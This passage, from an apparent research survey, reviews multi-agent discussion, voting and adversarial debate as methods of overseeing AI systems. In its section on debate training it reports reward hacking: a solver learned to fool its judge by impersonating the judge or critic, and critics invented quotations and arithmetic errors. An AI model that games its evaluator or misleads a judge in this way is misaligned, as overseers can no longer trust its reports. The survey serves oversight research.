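Aumann's theorem does not apply to agents that start from different priors. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. This might count against the assumption of a common prior, but such people may also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that a common prior is not enough for Aumann's proof. The agents must also have common knowledge of what the prior is and that both update on it by Bayes' rule. Agents from rival developers can hardly know this about each other.

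Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped the assumption of a common prior and found that two agents can still agree after on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world. The agents first exchange enough information for their remaining beliefs to fit a single prior, which may take on the order of D messages. With 30 independent yes-or-no facts, D is above a billion. The message count is an upper limit, so a better procedure might need fewer.

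Nayebi also proves that, even with a common prior, some problems with *N* agents and *M* separate questions require at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits. The factor of *M* is plausible, because the answer to one question need not help with another. The factor of *N*² is doubtful. In the problem used for the proof, each agent holds a number and the group has to estimate the sum. Nayebi counts the communication separately for every pair of agents, but the agents could pass a running total around the group and then announce the result, so the number of messages would grow only in proportion to *N*.

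**Misreporting.** If agent A always announces 10% to keep down its firm's share of the inspection bill, B can infer nothing from the figure about what A has seen. A record of past outcomes helps, as it does with overconfident voters, because B can learn to read A's 10% as 40% if 40% of the batches A rates at 10% turn out to be faulty. Collina and colleagues proved in 2024 that, even when A ignores the rules, a conversation-calibrated B gives a reply that is on average at least about as accurate as the figure A has just announced. But B cannot use outcomes to detect an agent that withholds its evidence and always announces the supplier's average fault rate, since that forecast is calibrated too.

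The limit of 1,000 rounds applies to perfectly calibrated agents. Collina and colleagues also give a version that allows for very small errors. With ε and δ at 0.1, the agents' average calibration errors, together with the rounding of the forecasts they respond to, must add up to less than about 0.03 percentage points. The older language models in Spiro's forecasting test had errors hundreds of times larger. Agents like these may still agree quickly and benefit from the exchange, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

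Collina and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their framework might explain why language models that read and revise each other's answers often reach a consensus and become more accurate. Such models exchange reasons as well as numbers, so they could solve the coin problem in one message if it included the right fact.

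## Discussion among agents looking for one answer

Language models can exchange facts and arguments as well as forecasts, so a discussion among them could in principle do better than a vote or an exchange of forecasts. In multi-agent discussion, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Researchers often call this method multi-agent debate, although the agents have no assigned sides.

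### How a discussion works

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe a 2023 proposal by Du and colleagues as the first method of this kind. A typical version has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own answer and the other agents' answers, and revises its answer using the others' as advice.
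3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

When three agents discuss a question and each writes three answers, they produce nine answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote among nine independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Discussion beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of four tests, but it had no advantage over the nine-answer vote on any of them, and voting was 2.3 points better on common-sense questions. Discussion also took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents repeatedly read each other's answers.

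### Discussion compared with voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set out to separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and judging which of two replies was more helpful or harmless. The copies then discussed their answers for two, three or five rounds. In one pattern every agent read all the answers, in another each agent read only some of them, and in the third a central agent read them all and wrote the revised answer.

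| Model and test | Single agent | Best discussion variant | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, average of seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, school mathematics | 75.7% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, sentence completion | 86.2% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with assigned roles, school mathematics | 80.5% | 89.0% | 93.7% |
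| Qwen2.5-7B with assigned roles, medicine | 78.9% | 84.2% | 82.4% |

For discussion, the table shows only the best result from nine combinations of pattern and length. Even so, discussion beat voting only in the last row. The researchers used copies of one model and told them to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer, so the test is weak evidence about teams of different models. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the best discussion result ranged from 1 point below the voting result to 0.7 points above it.

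The whole gap in the first row comes from arithmetic, where voting got 99% of problems right and the discussion variant with the best average got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting scored 73.2% and the discussion variant 73.4%. With Llama, however, voting stays about 2 points ahead even without arithmetic.

Some earlier evidence for discussion may reflect how agents formatted their answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to school mathematics problems with the method from Du's study, discussion scored 75% and voting 67%. When they told every agent to put its final answer in a standard format, discussion scored 89% and voting 94%.

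Zhang and colleagues compared five discussion methods with a single agent told to think step by step, using four models and nine benchmarks. Each method beat the single agent in at most 20% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. Du's method did better than the single agent in 14% of them and worse in 42%.

### Why discussion may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which agents count answers. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses each answer with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose all five agents start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Every agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

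On average, three of the five answers are right and two are wrong. This changes the weights from (3, 2) to (6, 4), which still gives 60%. A single round can move the agents' belief in either direction:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New weights | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 80% |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 70% |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 60% |
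| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 50% |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 30% |

Multiplying each possible new belief by its probability and adding the results gives exactly 60%. In later rounds, too, the agents' expected next belief equals their current one. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

In this example, one round of discussion lowers the five agents' chance of reaching a correct majority vote from 68% to 67%, because the agents all move in the same direction and their errors become correlated.

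Choi and colleagues support the theory by reporting that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from the first round of discussion to the fifth. But that comparison leaves out the change from the independent answers to the first round. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, whereas the five agents averaged 54% after one round of discussion and 49% after two. The martingale model does not predict this drop, so something in the exchange was making the agents' answers worse.

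The model also leaves out the main reason to expect discussion to help. Its agents count answers without weighing arguments, so a correct proof has no more influence than a lucky guess. They also all start with the same ability, so none can learn from a stronger agent. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Hu and colleagues, in which agents treat each other's answers as clues to a hidden concept behind the question and, under certain conditions, can do better through discussion than in the initial vote. The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions about what agents learn from an answer.

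For discussion to help, right answers must have more influence than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, average accuracy with Qwen rose as high as 84%. They also tried two rules that didn't use the key, in which agents either kept any answer that matched the majority or adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved the discussion on average, but neither beat the plain vote.

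### Diverse answers and calibrated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two ways of giving right answers an advantage. The first was to start from more varied answers. They generated ten answers to each question and chose five with as few repeats as possible. The share of questions on which at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama3.1-8B.

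A drawback of this selection is that it removes duplicates of the right answer. If six of ten agents give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong one, a random five contains three right answers on average, but the most varied five contains only one. The agents must then recognise the right answer by its quality. Zhu and colleagues prove that varied starting answers help, but they assume that more distinct answers never make success less likely. That assumption can fail if agents merely count answers.

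The second change was to have agents state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the models to give calibrated figures and to take account of the other agents' confidence. In the counting example, suppose each right answer adds 0.8 to its weight and each wrong answer adds 0.4. After one round, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to about 65%. If agents are more confident in their wrong answers, the expected belief in the right answer falls.

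With both changes, discussion beat a five-answer vote by an average of 1.7 points with Qwen and 2.4 points with Llama across six benchmarks. Part of this gain may come from extra training and computation, because the agents had practised on four of the six benchmarks and a five-round discussion requires many more answers than the vote. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to combine answers without rewarding calibrated confidence, which is a better control. Adding that reward raised accuracy by 2.0 points with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama. With varied starting answers alone, discussion beat the vote by only about a point.

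Using different models is another way to get varied answers. Zhang and colleagues found that every discussion method they tested improved when agents drew on several models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical agents overturned 43%.

### When each agent holds different facts

Discussion has a clearer advantage when no agent has enough information to answer alone. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, but the facts held by individuals, once pooled, reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts these tasks for language models.

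In one of them, four agents choose between evacuating people to North Hill, East Town or West City. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, while a tunnel leads to East Town and a bridge to West City. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving only the driveway to North Hill.

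Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The 80.7% is partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some. Voting without discussion would have helped little, because the agents were right only 8–22% of the time beforehand, depending on the model.

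The agents' main problem was not sharing the right facts. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 4% in ordinary discussion but 93% when the researchers attached each agent's information to its first message. Telling agents to share everything worked less well. On three tasks, agents told to do this scored 47%, while a single agent with all the facts scored 73%. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a similar weakness in groups of people, who spend more time discussing facts they all know than facts only one member knows.

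A more structured exchange recovered much of the loss. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the same 18 tasks from 4% to 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 73%, even though the agents were not told that their information differed.

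Li and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy by 35 points with three agents but by less than 1 point with seven. The groups worked on different tasks, so group size may not explain the whole difference. Still, adding agents to bring in more information does not guarantee that the group will use that information.

### Conformity and lost minority answers

An agent may also have the right answer and give it up. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how often models adopted a wrong answer from their peers. When all seven peers gave the wrong answer, small models (up to 4 billion parameters) conformed 28% of the time and large ones (at least 27 billion) 7%. One dissenting peer made large models slightly less likely to conform but did not help small ones, which mostly resisted only when the wrong answer had a narrow majority.

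Agents that give in to the majority may not have changed their minds. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models and found that agents that had yielded still represented the premise behind their original answer. Removing an agent's own earlier answer from its prompt also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%. Developers should therefore not treat a unanimous final round as several independent confirmations.

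Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a model of how this affects a group. It uses three rates:

- The withholding rate *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- The internalisation rate *a* is how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately.
- The net correction rate *γ* measures how strongly agents that see dissent tend to move from wrong to right rather than from right to wrong.

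A small minority with the right answer grows if voiced dissent corrects more agents than conformity converts, that is, if (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*. This is true when the withholding rate *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*), which is about 55% if *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5. With those values, the correct minority at first grows by 27% per round if *c* is 30% and shrinks by 17% per round if *c* is 70%.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks by comparing each agent's public answer with the one it gave when asked privately. The further a team's withholding rate was above its limit, the less the team tended to gain from discussion. This pattern also appeared on two of three outside benchmarks. When the researchers forced agents always to state the majority's answer, the gain almost disappeared, which suggests that withholding causes some of the damage. However, forcing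 agents never to withhold dissent helped only one of four models. The agents could post only a recommendation and at most one fact per turn, so free discussion might work differently.

When Mansuri and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, the agents gained more from discussion and privately adopted the majority's answer less often. Reasoning models also tended to share evidence that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion.

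Asking one agent to play the dissenter is not a general solution either. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, adding one such agent to a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

Longer discussions give agents more time to conform. Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten and found that accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, although it jumped in the tenth. They used only one dataset, but in Choi, Zhu and Li's experiments, the accuracy of Qwen agents that read all the answers also fell, from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Reducing contact between agents can improve accuracy. In Kaesberg's tests, having each agent write a draft before reading any others raised accuracy by about 3 points. Showing agents only the solutions from the previous round, with no other conversation,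 raised it by about 7 points.

### Teams with unequal members

Most of these experiments used small models or copies of a single model. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four different models, from older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Averaged over five benchmarks, a vote without discussion scored 55.0%, a vote after four rounds of discussion scored 60.8%, and the best single model scored 63.8%. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, but voting after discussion beat voting without it on all five and never beat the best model.

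Discussion probably does better here because the models on the team differ in ability. Without discussion, weaker models can outvote a stronger one, but in a discussion they can read its reasoning and change their answers. But if a developer knows which model is best for the task, using that model alone is cheaper and at least as accurate.

The study's headline figure, a loss of up to 41.1%, compares teams with an "expert" defined as whichever model happened to be right on each question. The abstract says the teams knew who the expert was, but the researchers calculated this figure for teams that did not. On the same benchmark, the loss fell to 24% when teams were told which model was most expert on each question. Across all five benchmarks, telling them raised their average to 68.0%, above the best single model, but developers would rarely know in advance which model to name.

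To see why teams make poor use of expertise, Pappu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, a task taken from research on human teams. One agent had expert information about every item. The teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's error when it worked alone, and telling the others who the expert was made no clear difference. The others often proposed a position between their own ranking and the expert's instead of deferring. Teams that compromised more did worse. Compromising may have protected the teams in another test, though, where one member tried to sabotage the ranking and did little damage.

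Discussing one question is also different from dividing up a large job. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) summarises evidence that teams tend to do better on work that splits into parallel parts and can do worse when the steps depend closely on each other. On such interdependent work, agents spend effort communicating and make coordination errors that a single agent would avoid.

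## Adversarial debate before a judge

In an adversarial debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each model gains only if the other loses, so it has a reason to hold out, whereas an agent in a discussion usually loses nothing by giving in to a mistaken majority. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate, hoping it would let people supervise systems whose answers they could not check unaided.

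### How a debate narrows a question

The two debaters each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debates train the model, which can afterwards answer questions without debating. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty should be the winning strategy, because a debater earns a reward for exposing its opponent's lies.

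In one example, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and climates, because the debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. If Alice changes her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she is in effect admitting defeat.

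Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split the range in two and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is false, and Bob points out a false one. Alice then has to split that half, and so on, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

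| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 | 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 2 in 95–97, 0 in 98–100 | 95–97 |
| 95–97 | 2 | 1 in 95–96, 1 at 97 | 95–96 |
| 95–96 | 1 | 1 at 95, 0 at 96 | 95 |

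The judge now only has to check whether 95 is prime. It is 5 × 19, so Alice loses. Because each step halves the range, a dispute about all the numbers up to a billion would take about 30 steps. If Alice had given the correct counts, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters who have unlimited computing power, it can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class that covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

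Real disputes can narrow in a similar way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one model writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The argument narrows to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is running, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the program.

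### Flaws that nobody can find

This narrowing works only if Bob can tell which half contains the lie. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that the narrowing can fail. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the questions were mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics. Debaters with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents could not rebut concisely, even when it was clear that there was a mistake somewhere. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

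Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is wrong, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. He has to guess which claim to challenge, so Alice will probably survive the challenge.

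Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) splits a claim into parts, and Bob (the estimator) estimates the probability of each combination of true and false parts. Alice then chooses a part to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats until a person judges one small claim. In each round, Alice receives a reward proportional to the inconsistency between Bob's old and new probabilities if it gets the direction right, and loses the same amount if it gets the direction wrong. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces Bob's new probability.

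Suppose exactly one of a claim's ten parts is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives every part a 90% chance of being true even though the whole claim is false. Whichever part Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob's figure is off by only 10 percentage points, and Alice earns little. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

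This lets Bob cheat in a new way, by casting a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments, in which a small doubt about each part cannot cause a large doubt about the conclusion. The parameter ρ measures how much the doubt can grow. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. When two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

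Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win on average, and that Bob can counter a dishonest Alice without needing much more computation than she uses. These guarantees have practical limits. Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the splitting, so with a ρ of 4 and a depth of 3 it is 1/256. Any error in Bob's estimates must be smaller still, or it will hide the difference between honest and dishonest play. Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. Some correct arguments have no stable version, and the protocol rejects them.

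### Human judges

Early experiments suggested that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates did not help people who could read the source text themselves. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser when only the debaters could read the text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. When Kenton and colleagues gave debaters no text hidden from the judge that year, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

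Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. The 507 human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic, chose a statement before and after the exchange. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one of the statements, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions.

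Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group started unusually low, and guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The two groups' final accuracy differed by only 9 points, which could be due to chance with about a hundred judges in each group. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related statement instead of the one debated, accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing.

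The judges' confidence was informative but too high. Those who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all the judges in the same pool. Carro and colleagues got the study's best result by combining individual answers into panels and weighting the votes by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of that rise came from the debate, since individual judges were already right 61.3% of the time afterwards. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve the judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

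People can also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring, which exploits the tendency to cling to first impressions. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

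Liu and colleagues had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges, so the figure applies to tricks that had already shown promise. Only one side used these tricks. If both sides learned them, the effects might cancel out, but the debaters would still put their effort into rhetoric.

### Model judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive to assess every debate in training, so a developer would want models to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues therefore had several models weaker than the debaters judge the same debates.

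| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss for Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant at the 5% level. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by a similar amount with a single adviser, from 84.4% to 76.6%. All the models in the table except Gemma were far more accurate than the human judges after the debate, although the paper's title favours humans. These models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could reduce it.

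Carro and colleagues also instructed models to begin with true or false beliefs about the topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, but left Claude Sonnet 4 at 50.8%. The models had to argue from the assigned belief but also give it up for strong reasons, so the differences may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

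Whether debate helps may depend on whether the critic knows better than the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems. For three pairs, debate beat a single adviser by roughly 14 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For the other two, it made almost no difference. In every pair, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that was not enough for debate to help. The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

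Panels of model judges tended to conform, as did the discussion groups described earlier. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing two to hold one belief and the third to hold the opposite. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell even when the majority held the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. When consensus was optional, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time.

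Mixed panels did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on a panel of seven judges drawn from five models, but the judges also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain. Shared mistakes again limit panels that vote without discussion. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

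### Training with debate

All these debates used models without further training, but the 2018 proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that such training made judges more accurate, but their debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues let the model choose its own answer, so they could test whether debate also taught it to solve problems.

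The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved each problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The judge did not learn during training, and neither it nor the debaters saw the correct answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob.

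Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge, an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy remained high after peaking.

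Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

Bob, the critic, could also exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge almost as accurate as the normal one.

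Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. If these objections make the judge accept only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the judge makes many mistakes, but the solver is still three times as likely to win with a right solution as with a wrong one. These mistakes do more harm to anyone who relies on the judge's verdicts than to the solver's accuracy.

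The rewards influenced the agents more than the instructions did. The researchers prompted Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but Bob learned to attack them anyway because it received more reward when Alice lost. In another test, they prompted Alice to give wrong answers. Alice learned to ignore the prompt and eventually reached about its usual accuracy, apparently because it was easier to win with a correct solution. But when the researchers told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, it kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them.

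### Rewards for winning, agreeing and informing

If the reward for winning makes critics dishonest, a different reward might be better. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three rewards. Competitive agents take opposite sides and try to persuade the judge. Consensus-seeking agents try to agree, much like those in the previous section. Collaborative agents try to inform the judge by adding evidence the other has missed and conceding its correct points. The paper uses these rewards only in its mathematical analysis. In the experiments, the agents were told to behave in these ways, without any training.

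The agents had to detect mistakes in GPT-4's work on three tasks: writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence and deciding whether a question was answerable. The first agent's model was also the judge. The table shows F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 combines the share of real mistakes that a system catches with the share of its reported mistakes that are real, and gives more weight to the first.

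| First agent (also judge) and second agent | Better single agent | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competition did far worse than the other methods, mainly because the judge missed many more mistakes. Competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. The collaborative method beat consensus-seeking by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. GPT-4o-mini would have done better alone than with the weaker Mistral model as a partner.

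A small lead in F2 should not count for much, because the measure favours systems that flag answers often. A system that flagged every answer would score 83 if half of them contained a mistake. F1, which weights the two shares equally, confirms the main result. In a single run with the first pair, competition scored 60.1, consensus-seeking 76.1 and collaboration 76.3.

Besides having a different goal from the competitive agents, the collaborative agents checked quotations against the source, looked for weaknesses in their own claims, stated their confidence and skipped the debate when they already agreed. When Chen and colleagues let competitive agents skip such debates too, their scores rose but stayed below the collaborative agents' scores for every pair.

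### Whether competitive messages carry information

Chen and colleagues explain the failure of competition with the theory of cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. Alice wants the judge to decide there is a mistake and Bob wants the judge to decide there isn't, whatever the truth. If the judge cannot check what they say, each does best to send the most persuasive message, which can be the same whether or not there is a mistake. Such messages carry no information, so a rational judge ignores them. A judge that put the chance of a mistake at 60% before the debate still puts it at 60% afterwards. Game theorists call this kind of Nash equilibrium a babbling equilibrium.

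The argument assumes that the same messages are available, and equally persuasive, whatever the truth. This assumption fails in a debate about whether a number is prime. Bob can show the judge that 95 is 5 × 19, but he has no such factorization to show for 97. When only one side can produce evidence that the judge can check, that side gains by producing it, and babbling is no longer an equilibrium. Competition can therefore inform the judge to the extent that the judge can verify the debaters' evidence.

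Chen and colleagues go on to rank the rewards, with informing at least as good as agreeing, and agreeing at least as good as winning. But a game can have several equilibria, and the ranking uses the worst one for competition and the best one for the other two. The authors describe their result on competition as a worst case that is compatible with successful debates elsewhere. Even so, a fair ranking would have to treat all three rewards alike:

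| Reward for | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | Both babble, if the judge cannot check their claims | Each side shows the checkable evidence in its favour |
| Agreeing | Both always give the same answer, whatever the evidence | Both give the answer that their combined evidence supports |
| Informing | Both stay silent, if their facts are useful only together | Both share all their evidence |

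In the worst case, two agents that always report "no mistake" agree perfectly and tell the judge nothing. Even agents rewarded for informing the judge can end up silent. In Chen and colleagues' definition, each agent's reward is the information that its own message adds. The two agents in the section on exchanging forecasts each see one coin toss and have to establish whether the results match. If one stays silent, the other earns nothing by revealing its toss, because a single toss gives no information about a match, so it is an equilibrium for both to stay silent. If either agent's evidence is useful by itself, however, an agent with this reward does gain by revealing it, so collaboration keeps a real advantage over cheap talk.

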